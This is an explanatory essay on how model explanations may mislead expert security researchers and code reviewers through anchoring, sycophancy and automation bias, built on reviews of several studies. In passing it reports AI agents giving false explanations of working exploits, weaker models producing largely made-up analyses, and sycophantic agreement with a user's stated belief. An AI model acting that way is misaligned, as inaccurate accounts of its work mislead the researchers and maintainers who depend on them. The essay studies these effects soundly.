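# Anchoring, sycophancy and automation bias among expert security researchers using AI

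## How model explanations can mislead a security researcher

Vulnerability researchers look for flaws that let someone break a program's security, usually so that developers can fix them before an attacker exploits them. Much of this work is reading other people's code, and researchers now commonly use large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, to help with it. A researcher can paste a function into a model, ask what it does or whether a suspected bug is real, and argue if the answer looks wrong.

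A model's right and wrong answers look much alike. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026), who leads development of the data-transfer program curl, described the AI-written reports it receives as “polished, professional, often wrong about security”, though he added that they are accurate often enough. A beginner has little experience to help check such answers. Few experiments have shown experienced vulnerability researchers a model's mistakes, so it is largely untested whether their years of reading code help, as most people would expect.

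### How a researcher finds a flaw

Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, asked 16 reverse engineers to retrace a recent job while an interviewer watched and asked questions. Reverse engineers work out what a program does from its compiled form, without the source code. Those in the study began with an overview of the program, scanned the parts that looked promising, and then ran experiments to test particular suspicions, returning to scanning with what they had learned. They did most of the early work by reading, and ran the program when they had something definite to test.

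The suspicions are hypotheses, which engineers then test. An engineer who sees a call to `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking that it fits in the destination, may suspect an overflow and check whether input of unlimited length can reach the call. Experience helps engineers spot familiar patterns, which Votipka and colleagues call beacons, and decide where to look, since nobody reads a large program line by line. The sixteen interviews show that skilled people work from partial readings and that leaving things unread is part of the skill, but they cannot establish how common or effective these habits are.

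*Decompiling the Synergy*, by Basque, Doria and colleagues, surveyed 153 practitioners in 2024 and 2025 who had used models for reverse engineering, asking where in their work they used them. Of the respondents, 43.1% were students and 41.2% had more than three years' experience. By far the most common use was summarising what a function does (63.7%), followed by recognising well-known functions (28.8%) and giving variables meaningful names (28.1%). Only 17.1% asked the model to find vulnerabilities. Most respondents gave the model output from a decompiler, a tool that turns machine code back into approximate, readable source code. So they typically read the model's answers during the overview or the scan, before they had a hypothesis, and those answers shaped which hypotheses they came up with. Respondents also complained that incorrect or misleading answers wasted their time.

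By 2026 some organisations had moved researchers from the start of the process to the end, where they check what models have found. At Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, model agents map the code, propose hypotheses about flaws and vote on them, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* (2026). A consultant must then reproduce each confirmed finding before it counts. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), security engineers similarly review the models' findings before the maintainers of open-source software see them. By the time these reviewers look at the code, a model has already written an account of it.

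Researchers also have a lot to check. In June 2026, 21 organisations reported about 1,500 high-severity and critical vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record, according to a count by the research institute Epoch AI cited in The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*.

### How good the findings were in 2026

Current models find many real flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report of 22 May, covers Claude Mythos Preview, a model then open only to selected partners. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, examined 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical in severity. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) real and confirmed the high or critical rating for 1,094 (62.4%). The model had therefore overrated the severity of 493 real flaws, about three times the number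 of false findings (165). The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic had withheld the details and that developers had patched almost none of the flaws.

In mid-October OpenAI ran a chain of agents over the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, reports 948 flaws through which an ordinary user could gain greater privileges on the machine, found at a cost of $1.2 million. The agents began with 2,308 candidates and reproduced 1,724 of them (74.7%), according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of those had worked through a different flaw from the one assigned, so the agents' explanation of why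 they worked was false.

On 5 November Anthropic's scanning service sent curl's maintainers 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs with no security consequence, and classed three as no bug at all. The fix proposed in the remaining report would have removed correct code and created the vulnerability it warned of. Curl is unusually well audited, and its maintainers had recently raised their bar for calling something a vulnerability, so five in 45 is a poor guide to other projects, but the kind of mistake probably does generalise. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, writes that invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring of 2026, but that models still struggle to tell a bug from a vulnerability, as human reporters do. A report that describes the code accurately but misjudges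 its security takes a maintainer hours to assess, whereas an invented one is easy to reject.

All these figures cover only flaws that a model reported, not code that it passed over or labeled safe. Missing a real flaw may be a more serious mistake for a researcher than reporting a false one, because no maintainer writes back to correct it.

### One function, four effects

Here is an invented fragment of a network service:

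```c
/* the caller */
if (len > packet_size) return ERROR;   /* packet_size can reach 1500 */
copy_name(packet, len);

/* the function under review */
void copy_name(const char *packet, size_t len) {
    char name[256];
    memcpy(name, packet, len);         /* copies len bytes */
}
```

A function copies network data into a 256-byte buffer (a reserved stretch of memory). A researcher asks a model whether the copy is safe. The model's answer is that the copy is safe because the caller has already checked the length.

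The caller does check a length, but only to keep the program from reading past the end of the packet. A 1,000-byte packet can still run past the end of `name` and overwrite adjacent memory. This is a buffer overflow, which attackers can often use to take over the program. The model's statement is a false assurance, a wrong statement that a safety check exists. (A false alarm is a wrong statement that a check is missing.) The researcher could go wrong here in several ways, and an experimenter can tell them apart by changing one thing at a time.

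**Anchoring** is keeping a judgment too close to the first account or value one was given. In the best-known demonstration, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people saw a random number before estimating what percentage of the United Nations was made up of African countries. Those who saw 65 estimated 45%, and those who saw 10 estimated 25%, as Shahriar, Cai and colleagues recount in *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026). A test for anchoring in the buffer example would give two groups of researchers the same material in a different order. One group reads the model's account and then the code, and the other reads the code first. If more people in the group that began with the account call the copy safe, they have anchored on the account. A note from a colleague could have the same effect.

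**Confirmation bias** is seeking or reading evidence so that it fits what one already believes. A researcher who believes that somebody checks the length opens the caller, sees `if (len > packet_size)` and moves on, while one who expects an overflow wonders what the packet size has to do with 256. An experimenter can test for this bias without a model by changing what people believe before they read the caller, keeping the code the same, and recording which lines they open and how they interpret them.

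**Sycophancy** is a model's tendency to agree with the view its user has expressed, whether or not that view is right. To test for it, experimenters send the same code twice, once with "I think the caller checks this" and once with "I think this overflows", and compare the answers. Only the stated belief changes, and the result doesn't depend on human judgement, so they can test models on thousands of code samples without recruiting participants. Shahriar and colleagues point out that sycophancy requires an explicitly stated user belief. A model that calls vulnerable code safe in reply to a neutral question has made an ordinary mistake.

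**Automation bias** is giving a machine's output more weight than its reliability deserves. To test for it, an experimenter could have one group judge vulnerable code alone and another judge it with the model's answer. If more people in the second group call the code safe, the answer misled them. Whether that is a bias depends on how often the model is right. Someone who follows a tool that is right 95 times in 100, and has no time to check, will be wrong the other five times without having given the tool too much weight. The experimenter also needs some evidence that it matters that the advice came from a machine, and could get it by attributing the same answer to a human colleague. An experiment that only adds a model's answer before the code cannot separate automation bias from anchoring, because the advice comes from a machine and is also the first thing people read.

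Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on the machine's wrong advice, such as marking `copy_name` safe because the model did. A curl maintainer who applied that backwards patch would have made this kind of error and introduced a new vulnerability. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, the model might list three flaws elsewhere in the file but not mention `copy_name`, so the researcher never looks at it. Omissions are harder to study because the output may contain no wrong sentence to point to.

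The effects can also reinforce one another. Say the researcher half believes that the copy is safe, tells the model so, and gets agreement. This feels like a second opinion, but it is weaker evidence the more often the model would have agreed even if the copy were unsafe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model asked neutrally calls safe code safe 90% of the time and vulnerable code safe 30% of the time. A researcher who starts at even odds and gets the answer "safe" should now be 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75% confident. If the researcher's stated belief raises the figure for vulnerable code from 30% to 80%, the same answer justifies only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53% confidence, barely more than before asking. The researcher can't tell the difference from the answer's wording. Remaining 75% confident would be automation bias, because the researcher would be relying too heavily on a sycophantic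 answer, and may then read the caller looking for confirmation.

### Measuring over-reliance

To compare experts with novices one needs a number:

over-reliance = error rate with wrong advice − error rate without advice

Measuring over-reliance requires giving some people wrong advice and comparing them with a group that gets none. Researchers have done this with experts in other professions. In the buffer example, with invented figures, 20% of experts and 50% of novices call the copy safe without advice. When the model falsely assures them that it is safe, 45% of experts and 70% of novices do. Over-reliance is 45 − 20 = 25 percentage points for the experts and 70 − 50 = 20 for the novices. The experts still make fewer errors, but the bad advice raises their error rate more. An experimenter who compared only the people given advice would see 45% against 70% and wrongly conclude that expertise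 protects against bad advice.

The subtraction also has a weakness. Half the novices would have been wrong without the advice, so the advice could mislead only the other half. Among people who would otherwise have been right, it misled 25 of 80 experts (31%) and 20 of 50 novices (40%). By this measure, the advice harmed the novices more, even though the data are the same. Both figures are worth knowing when the groups' starting accuracy differs widely, and a claim that holds on only one of them deserves little confidence.

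A model can still be worth using when the score is positive. Suppose experts have an error rate of 20% without the model, 10% when its advice is right and 45% when its advice is wrong. If the model is wrong one time in ten, their average error rate with it is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 45 = 13.5%, lower than without it. On these numbers, the model raises the average error rate only if it is wrong more than about 29% of the time. That average is somewhat reassuring for a team working through thousands of findings, but less so if the misses are concentrated among the flaws that attackers most want.

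### What “expertise protects” could mean

People who say that expertise protects may mean that experts make fewer mistakes unaided, that wrong advice harms them less (in the sense just defined), or that they are better at judging when to distrust the model, accepting its advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. One of these claims can be true when another is false. In the invented figures, experts make fewer mistakes unaided but lose more points to wrong advice than non-experts do. An expert who ignores every model answer isn't harmed by the wrong ones, but shows no judgement about which to distrust.

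The argument for protection runs from the first claim to the others, and it needs several premises on the way.

The claim that model explanations mislead experts assumes that experts can judge the code correctly on their own. The evidence for that assumption comes from comparing experts and novices as they work on the same code without a model. Job titles and years of experience are a weak substitute for this comparison, because someone with ten years in web security may never have had to trace a length check through C code.

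Experts must also keep using that ability after the model has answered. The evidence for this is a record of which functions people opened and whether they read the caller before giving a verdict. This premise is perhaps the weakest, given what Votipka and colleagues observed, though methodical outsiders may think it the safest. Experts save effort by closely reviewing only the parts where they are most likely to find something, and "the caller has already checked the length" is a respectable reason to skip the caller. For example, an expert who opens the caller half the time and spots the fault in 90% of those cases catches 45% of such errors, while a novice who always opens it and spots the fault half the time catches 50%.

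The researcher's check must also expose the mistake. To test this, an experimenter would need wrong advice of varying subtlety and the code that refutes it. The mistake is easy to expose in the buffer example because the faulty check is one line away. In a compiled program, the caller may be hard to find. Running the program does not always reveal the mistake either. The OpenAI reviewers had 20 exploits that worked, each with a wrong explanation.

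Noticing that a model's explanation conflicts with their own reading of the code protects experts only if they then trust their own reading. Recording their verdicts before and after they see the model's answer would show whether they do, and in which direction they switch. Experience might make researchers more willing to overrule the model, but it might just as easily make them less willing, because they have learned how often they are wrong about unfamiliar code. A researcher who disputes the model's answer may also get a different one merely because they objected.

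To show that researchers know when to distrust a model, a study must also show that they reject its advice selectively. It needs to mix right and wrong advice so that participants can't guess which is coming, then compare how often they accept each. If all the advice is wrong, a researcher who rejects everything gets a perfect score. The same researcher would have rejected all 1,587 real findings in Anthropic's sample along with the 165 false ones.

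## Expert and novice reverse engineers working with a model

Basque and colleagues invited their survey respondents to an experiment, and 48 of them produced usable results. The researchers presented it at the security conference NDSS in February 2026 and describe it as the first comparison of experts and novices reverse engineering with and without a language model. They did not deliberately include wrong advice, which some experiments in other professions have done. Participants saw only the mistakes the models happened to make, so the experiment cannot yield an over-reliance score. It does show what experts and novices gained from a model and some of what they got wrong.

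### How the experiment worked

Half the participants called themselves experts and averaged six years of experience; the rest called themselves novices and averaged two. The team recruited students, university researchers and staff from six security companies, mostly through personal and professional contacts. Each participant worked on two programs through a web browser, using the decompiler IDA Pro, and had a model for one of them, chosen at random. They had to explain how to read a secret string called the flag, as in capture-the-flag hacking contests. Together they spent 109 hours and produced 96 write-ups.

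The first program, RPC, is a server that decodes, decompresses and decrypts whatever a client sends. Only the administrator can load the flag. The administrator's name is in the program, and the key that protects the password comes from the clock, so an attacker can guess that key. The second program, Secrets, is a file manager that encrypts its users' files. Its `show` command accepts the path `../admin/.shadow`, which leads out of the user's folder to a hash of the administrator's encryption key. Since the key depends on only two bytes, an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities. Each program has 26 functions and fewer than 500 lines, and neither solution involves a buffer overflow.

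Participants right-clicked on a function and chose a task for the model from a menu: summarise the function, name it, name its variables, identify a known algorithm, explain a library function or look for vulnerabilities. The plugin sent the model a prompt written by the team, along with the decompiled text of that one function. Participants could also type into a chat box. They made 1,517 requests, of which 625 were for summaries and only 34 were to look for vulnerabilities. The menu prompts did not let users include their own opinions, and people used the chat box just 75 times, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about sycophancy or about what happens when a researcher argues with a model.

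A write-up earned a point for each of seven observations and an eighth for a fully correct solution. Two researchers marked all 96 independently and agreed on every point in 82 of them. Three of the seven observations for RPC, and two of the seven for Secrets, consist of naming a standard algorithm, which is what the models did best. The scheme as described takes nothing off for false statements, so someone who reported a nonexistent flaw lost time but no points.

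### What the model changed

The main measure is the rate of understanding, a participant's score divided by the minutes they spent. Novices averaged 0.04 points a minute without a model and 0.07 with one. Basque and colleagues used the unrounded figures to calculate a rise of about 98%. If the model had no effect, the probability of a difference at least this large would be 3% (p = 0.03). Experts averaged about 0.08 points a minute, and their small gain with a model was not statistically significant.

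Novices with a model did not differ significantly from experts with or without one. The team's conclusion that the model brought novices up to expert level is too strong, because finding no significant difference between groups of 24 does not show that the groups are equal. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, acknowledges this before turning to a different kind of test. Likewise, 24 people may have been too few to show whether a model moderately helped or hurt the experts.

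The novices' results also varied widely, which the average doesn't show. When the team ranked everyone by their rate on the program where they had a model, the top ten were five novices and five experts, but the bottom ten were nine novices and one expert. Everyone had the same menu and the same models, yet some novices kept pace with the best experts while others made almost no progress.

Some of the novices' gain may come from how the write-ups were marked. A novice can earn a point by asking the model what a function does and copying the answer, for example that it decrypts data with TEA, an old and simple cipher. The answer may also help them understand the program better, since they can stop reading a function once they know it is a cipher. But an expert who had already recognised the cipher would save a few minutes and gain no points from the same answer.

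It is also unclear how much better the experts were than the novices without a model. Basque and colleagues give average scores of 4.79 for experts and 3.12 for novices on the program they analysed unaided, but these equal the averages over all sessions, aided and unaided. Either the model didn't change either group's average score and novices only reached theirs faster, or the team included aided work in the unaided figures by mistake. A mistake seems more likely, because they give the novices' unaided rate as 0.06 in this comparison and as 0.04 in the main result. Experts were still very probably better at the work, since they outscored novices on both programs over all sessions (5.38 to 3.79 on RPC and 4.21 to 2.46 on Secrets).

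Participants liked the model more than these results would suggest. Afterwards, 44 of the 48 agreed that it had helped them understand functions faster, and 34 said they were more confident in their solution when they had used it. The 153 survey respondents had been less positive, with about 68% calling models useful only some of the time. Experts in particular praised features that had no measurable effect on their performance, such as the explanations of library functions. The team does not split the confidence ratings by expertise, so they cannot show whether experts became more confident without performing better, which would suggest automation bias.

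People who said they often used models for reverse engineering did not understand more or work faster than the others either. They made fewer requests, about 20 compared with 35, on the program they analyzed with the model's help.

### Familiar code, custom code and names

Experts' overall rate barely changed with a model, but they spent their time differently. They were much faster on four functions that implement standard algorithms. The gain is given as up to 2.4 times in the abstract and at least 248% in the body. These figures cannot both be right, but either would be a large saving. Experts with a model were at least 314% slower on two functions written specially for these programs, and they returned to one of these, a request handler, up to 14 times more often.

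Basque and colleagues interpret this as experts spending the time they saved on the code that needed it. That would be sensible, since the custom functions held most of what a solver had to work out. But an expert misled by a summary of an unfamiliar function would also spend longer on it and keep returning to it. The team does not report whether the summaries of those two functions were accurate, which one would need to know to distinguish between these explanations.

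Compiling a program usually removes the names of its functions and variables, so reverse engineers make up new ones as they work. They can then rely on a name like `decode_packet` instead of rereading the code. With a model, experts' total of names, types and comments rose from 54 to 84, and novices' from 41 to 67. Participants' understanding scores correlated with the number of these items they made themselves, but not with the number the model made.

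The team suggests that naming a function is part of understanding it, because it forces the analyst to commit to a hypothesis about what the function does. Another of their results fits this: participants who read a model's summary and then renamed the function by hand, which happened 154 times, tended to have higher rates of understanding. The causation could easily run the other way, though, since people name what they have understood. Somebody who is lost can't think of a name and may click "rename" in the hope that it will help.

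Basque and colleagues report that the models correctly named functions implementing known algorithms 85% of the time, against 66% for humans. They call the difference significant, but the p-value they print is 0.4, far above their threshold of 0.05. It may be a misprint for 0.04. On the other 37 functions, which were custom, the models were right 57% of the time and humans 65%, with no significant difference. A wrong name does lasting damage because the analyst sees it again wherever the program calls that function. For example, if a model renamed the caller of `copy_name` to `validate_length`, the name would falsely suggest that the copy was safe, even though nobody had asked whether it was.

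### Three invented overflows

In 20 of the 96 write-ups, the participant described something that the program does not do. Ten of these came from people working with a model and ten from people working without one, 21% of the write-ups in each group, so on that count the model did no net harm. The kind of error differed, however. All ten of the unaided write-ups with errors contained misclassifications, meaning wrong descriptions of something real. Seven of the ten aided ones contained only misclassifications, and the other three reported a flaw that did not exist.

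Each of those three participants had asked the model to look for vulnerabilities in RPC. The model suggested a buffer overflow, in a different function each time, and each participant included it in the write-up. The numbers are very small, but the link to the model does not depend on statistics, because the team could compare the model's answers with what the participants then wrote.

Basque and colleagues do not say whether the three were experts or novices. Their introduction says that hallucinations harmed experts “in some cases”, especially when looking for vulnerabilities, which suggests that at least one of the three was an expert. A summary by EURECOM, the French research institute where one of the team works, goes much further, claiming that experts “frequently followed the lead” when a model suggested a flaw that did not exist, and that suggestions from the model misled participants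 in about 20% of sessions. The second claim is wrong on the team's own figures, since half of the 20 write-ups with a misunderstanding came from people who had no model. The first may rest on recordings that the team will not release, to protect participants' privacy. The published results show only that invented overflows misled between zero and three of the 24 experts, a range consistent with both of the answers one might hope to test.

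The three spent at least 231% longer than average on the functions concerned and still reported the suggested overflow. This doesn't look like the simplest form of automation bias, in which people accept the machine's output without checking it. They may have looked for evidence of an overflow and found it, which would be confirmation bias, or they may have been unable to rule it out. They may even have found those functions puzzling before they asked the model.

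The plugin probably made false alarms more likely because it sent the model a single function and asked what was wrong with it. A model that sees `copy_name` without its caller cannot determine whether the length has already been checked, and asking it to find vulnerabilities encourages it to report one. A researcher who can open the caller can judge this better than the model could.

At least one expert, E22, rejected a false alarm, writing that the model had claimed a use-after-free, a bug in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, where there was none. Five participants said unprompted that they distrusted the vulnerability feature, more than for any other item on the menu. Judging whether experts were better than novices at rejecting false alarms would require knowing how many each group received and believed. The team does not report how many of the 34 answers were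 wrong. People may have believed every false alarm they received, if only three answers were wrong, or just one in ten, if 30 were.

Participants who made more requests for vulnerabilities scored lower (p = 0.01), and the team treats this as evidence that the feature did harm. It probably did harm the three who received invented overflows, at least by wasting their time. For the rest, doing badly could have led to the requests. Someone who understands a program knows which function holds the flaw and has no need to ask, while someone who is still stuck after an hour may try every item on the menu. With only 34 requests among 48 people, a few struggling participants could produce much of the correlation. Repeated questions raise the same difficulty. The bottom ten made 3.43 requests per function and the top ten made 1.71, but confusion could be either the cause or the result of asking again.

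All three recorded fabrications were false alarms. The team did not look for the opposite error, in which a model's answer leads someone to overlook a real flaw. The scoring could not have identified such an error, because it would appear only as a missing point, just as if the participant had missed the flaw without the model's influence. One expert, E8, described this kind of error without prompting. E8 admitted to hurrying and relying too much on the model, and said "sometimes it caused me to miss important details," though this is one person's recollection. Another expert, E9, said they would not want a novice to use the tool, for fear that novices would get through programs without understanding them.

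### Mistakes without a model

Hackers make many mistakes even when working without a model. In *Watching over the shoulder of a professional* (2024), Ford, Soneji and colleagues studied 30 YouTube recordings, made between 2014 and 2020, of 11 hackers solving practice challenges they had apparently not seen before. The researchers counted 117 mistakes. Together with seven technical faults, these took up 40% of the working time on average, ranging from 3% to 75% across challenges. The true average is probably lower, because the researchers chose only recordings with at least one mistake.

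The hackers made most of their mistakes while writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. Fifty mistakes involved reading or writing memory, such as miscalculating an address, 41 were programming slips such as typing errors, 14 were plans that could not work, and 12 were misuses of a debugger or similar tool. Few were misreadings of the program under attack, though one hacker misread a string in the machine code, so the 40% is not a baseline for how often experts misunderstand a program. A closer baseline is the NDSS study, where ten of the 48 unaided write-ups were flawed, although those write-ups came from both novices and experts.

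Ford and colleagues also describe how the hackers found out they were wrong. Half the mistakes produced a visible sign, such as a crash or the wrong output, within 24 seconds, and the hacker usually noticed a few seconds later. Mistakes lasted much longer when there was no visible sign. In one case, a hacker used an address from the wrong table, saw the crash he was expecting anyway, and realised his mistake only much later, while explaining his approach to viewers. Six of the unworkable plans never produced a sign, and the hackers saw the problem only by thinking it through, in most cases after 9 to 23 minutes.

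On 18 occasions, advice from viewers fixed a mistake or saved considerable time. The viewers were useful partly because they had not started with the hacker's assumptions. A model might help an expert in a similar way.

These people were streaming challenges of beginner to intermediate difficulty, and the researchers note that some of them may not be of professional standard. Professionals overlook things too. According to Dark Reading's *Hacker Fails for the Win*, a director of vulnerability research at the security company Trellix described trying to crack a patient monitor's passwords before finding them printed in its documentation.

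The recordings suggest that skilled hackers depend heavily on running code to find out when they are wrong. This works for exploits and for false alarms, where a researcher can try to trigger the supposed flaw and see that nothing happens. It works badly for a false assurance that a function is safe, because a program with an undiscovered overflow runs normally on ordinary input, and a researcher who thinks the function is safe has little reason to attack it.

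### Asking at first sight of a function

Basque and colleagues found that people who consulted a model early did best, though one might expect them to do worst if early accounts anchor people. The researchers sorted participants by how many times they had visited a function before making their last request about it. Those who mostly made all their requests on the first visit averaged 0.13 points a minute, against 0.08 for everyone with a model, and nine of the top ten worked this way. This group has 11 people in the text and 14 in the accompanying graph.

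There are several reasons not to take this as evidence against anchoring. The sorting depends on when a participant stopped asking, so anyone who came back confused and asked again dropped out of the first-visit group, leaving a higher share of people who understood quickly. Participants in that group may also have read the code before the model's account, since someone who studied a function for ten minutes, asked for a summary and left would still count. Finally, participants were not assigned to ask early or late, as they would be in a test of anchoring.

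Anchoring on a correct account saves time and does no harm. The models' summaries were probably right more often than not, particularly for standard algorithms, and most requests were about what a function does. People who start from the model's account should therefore do well on average, even if it anchors them strongly. The harm would appear in the minority of functions that the model described wrongly, and an average over whole sessions mixes those with all the others. The result gives some reason to think that a blanket rule against asking the model first would hurt reverse engineers more than it helped them, at least when they only want an overview. It is much weaker evidence about asking whether code is safe, which made up about 2% of the first-visit group's requests. Code reviewers who begin from a model's review are in a different position, since they start with a list of verdicts.

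### Debuggers and newer models

Participants could read the programs but not run them. One of the three people whose results the team discarded had solved a program by running it. The restriction kept the comparison controlled, but it also stopped participants from running a program to test a definite suspicion, as the reverse engineers in the study by Votipka and colleagues did. With a debugger, the three who reported an overflow could have sent the server a long message and watched what it did. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates how long false alarms go uncorrected in practice, at least for software that is easy to run. The restriction gives no similar reason to think that false assurances would be rarer.

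Participants labelled themselves as experts or novices. The experts had more years of experience and higher scores, which shows that they were better than these novices but does not place them among professional vulnerability researchers. The programs were small and free of obfuscation, the deliberate scrambling that makes real malware hard to read. Basque and colleagues write that 81% of participants thought the programs were representative of real software, but their table of answers shows 31 of 48 agreeing, or 65%. In the same table, 12 participants disagreed that the two programs were equally hard. Because assignment was random, a difference in difficulty does not systematically favour either condition, but it adds noise to an experiment that already had little statistical power for experts.

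The models have changed more than anything else. Participants chose among five, and the default, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. Doria and colleagues gave the same two programs to nine models working alone, with five attempts per program. They then repeated the test without a debugger. The best three models were GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 from Anthropic and Kimi K3, whose trained parameters anyone can download. On a seven-point version of the marking scheme, these three averaged 6.6 to 6.8 on RPC and 6.0 to 6.2 on Secrets. The ten best humans from the earlier experiment averaged 6.7 on RPC and 5.5 on Secrets. The models took about 11 minutes per program, while the humans took 75 minutes on RPC and 47 on Secrets.

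The human figures may overstate how well people do unaided. Doria and colleagues picked the best ten from all 48 participants on each program, and about half of those had a 2024 model to help them, though elsewhere the paper calls the ten unassisted. The models' results may also be too high, because the programs and their source code were public before some of the models finished training, so the models may have been trained on them. The test also covered only two small programs. Even so, it is hard to believe that GPT-4o could have done anything similar, so a study that found experts gained little from GPT-4o is poor evidence about what they would gain from these models.

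It is also poor evidence about the errors, and could mislead in either direction. Better models presumably invent fewer overflows. But the scoring scheme awards points for correct observations, so a write-up with a perfect score could still contain false statements, and Doria and colleagues do not count these for the strongest models. They did find unsupported claims in the lowest-scoring attempts. Of 17 attempts that scored zero, 12 had made at most two real requests for information about the program before producing a complete write-up, most of it necessarily made up. All of these came from models with downloadable parameters. A researcher shown only the write-up would have had to open the program to discover that it was made up.

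The strong models also leave a human checker less to work with. On RPC, about 86% of the best human performers' function views were returns to functions they had already seen, compared with 8% for the models. The human performers also renamed functions as they worked, while the strongest models never used their renaming and commenting tools. An expert who takes over from such a model receives a finished explanation and a program full of meaningless names. The expert has done none of the naming that went with understanding in the earlier experiment, and doing it afterward would take up much of the hour that the model saved. Doria and colleagues tested no one in that position, so it is unknown whether an expert would do that work or would trust the explanation because the model had been right every other time.

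## Code reviewers who start from a model's review

In most software teams, a colleague reviews each code change before it goes into the product. Some teams now have a model write a first review for the colleague to start from. This reviewer gets a list of findings about the whole program, unlike a reverse engineer who asks about one function. The reviewer may then assume that anything not on the list is fine.

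Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how such a list affects the person who receives it. Their participants were professional developers reviewing code for general quality. Nearly all the participants in the other reviewing and programming experiments described here were also developers or students, so the results apply to security specialists only to the extent that they read code as these participants do.

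### Three ways to start a review

The team recruited 28 working developers and one former developer who had gone back to university. They averaged 11.4 years of programming experience, and all but three had taken part in code review before. Each reviewed up to three small Java or Python programs of 75 to 528 lines, such as a stopwatch or a game of tic-tac-toe.

The researchers had planted 48 issues across the 12 program versions. About 70% of these made the code harder to maintain, such as duplicated code or documentation that contradicted what the code did. The others were functional faults, such as a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of base 16. The researchers avoided bugs that would crash the program, since a developer would normally catch those before asking for a review, and they did not set out to plant vulnerabilities.

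In one condition, participants reviewed the program with no help. In another, they started from a review that GPT-4 wrote when prompted only for a detailed review. In the third, they started from a review that listed exactly the planted issues. The researchers wrote this review, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told participants that a machine had generated it, to simulate a future tool that finds everything important. Participants could keep, edit or delete the comments they received and add their own.

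The team analysed 72 reviews, 24 per condition, chosen so that each condition covered the same programs equally often.

| Average per review, unless stated | No review provided | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review provided | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Of those, issues kept | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
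| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes spent (median in brackets) | 42 (37) | 56 (42) | 57 (50) |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

### What the reviewers accepted

Reviewers kept 89% of GPT-4's comments by the team's calculation, which presumably averages each review's percentage, since 7.1 out of 8.8 is 81%. They kept practically all of the researchers' comments, which were all correct, so they may have been judging the comments to some extent. But the two sets also differed in importance, and the team doesn't report how many of GPT-4's comments were wrong. Without that count, the high acceptance rate is not evidence of automation bias. Many of GPT-4's comments were suggestions that a reviewer would have little reason to reject, like one that called a method's logic sound and proposed adding code comments to explain it.

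Two developers who had not taken part rated the severity of the issues from 1 (no need to fix before approval) to 3 (must fix). The planted issues averaged 2.2, the extra issues that unaided reviewers found averaged 1.8, and GPT-4's extra issues averaged 1.6. The raters agreed only moderately, but gave opposite extremes to just 5% of the issues. So GPT-4's review lengthened the final reviews mainly by adding minor points. GPT-4 also missed some serious planted faults, including the base-8 conversion.

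Reviewers who started from GPT-4's review found half the planted issues, the same share as those who started without one. Tufano and colleagues estimated that the review had almost no effect on the odds of finding a planted issue, but the margin of error is wide enough that it could have halved or doubled those odds. They acknowledge that 24 reviews per condition may be too few.

The reviews also did not save time. Average times were about 15 minutes longer with a review than without one, though the differences were not statistically significant. Even a correct comment takes time to read and check against the code. Participants with the complete review spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, while those who wrote everything themselves spent 12.

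More experienced participants were more confident, by about half a point for every 20 years of programming, but were not detectably better at finding the planted issues. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to who has found the issues. The team chose programs that any seasoned developer could understand, so experience may still help on harder code. The analysis does not compare how more and less experienced reviewers responded to the model's review, so it can't show whether experience protected them from its influence.

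### What the model left out

Individual reviewers commented on about the same number of lines in every condition, but as a group, those who started from GPT-4's review covered fewer different lines (371 compared with 484). On the Java number-conversion program, three unaided reviewers raised eight issues in places where neither of the other two had commented, while three reviewers who had GPT-4's review raised three such issues. Tufano and colleagues conclude that reviewers focused on the places the model had pointed out.

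That may be right, but part of the narrowing would occur without any anchoring. If three reviewers read every line with equal care and then kept the same seven comments from the model, their reviews would still overlap heavily. The measure records where people commented, and a reviewer may read a line closely without commenting on it. The team's software recorded events such as opening, switching and editing files, which cannot show which lines somebody read.

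The planted issues are better evidence of errors of omission. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of these issues on average, and unaided reviewers found about half. If the reviewers who started from GPT-4's review had kept its 42% and found half of the rest, they would have reached 0.42 + (0.5 × 0.58) = 71%. They reached about 50%, so they added very little to the model's list. The team attributes this to bias from seeing the list first.

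Another possibility is that people and GPT-4 tend to find the same easy issues. If the issues GPT-4 missed were also the hardest for people, unaided reviewers would have missed most of them too, and seeing GPT-4's review did no harm. Comparing how often reviewers found the issues GPT-4 missed, with and without its review, could separate the two explanations. Tufano and colleagues report overall totals instead, though their data are public.

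GPT-4's review of the Python stopwatch program reported no issues, although the program contained four planted ones. This is close to the situation that should worry a security researcher most. The paper gives no separate result for the stopwatch, and one would have proved little, because each program had an average of two reviews per condition.

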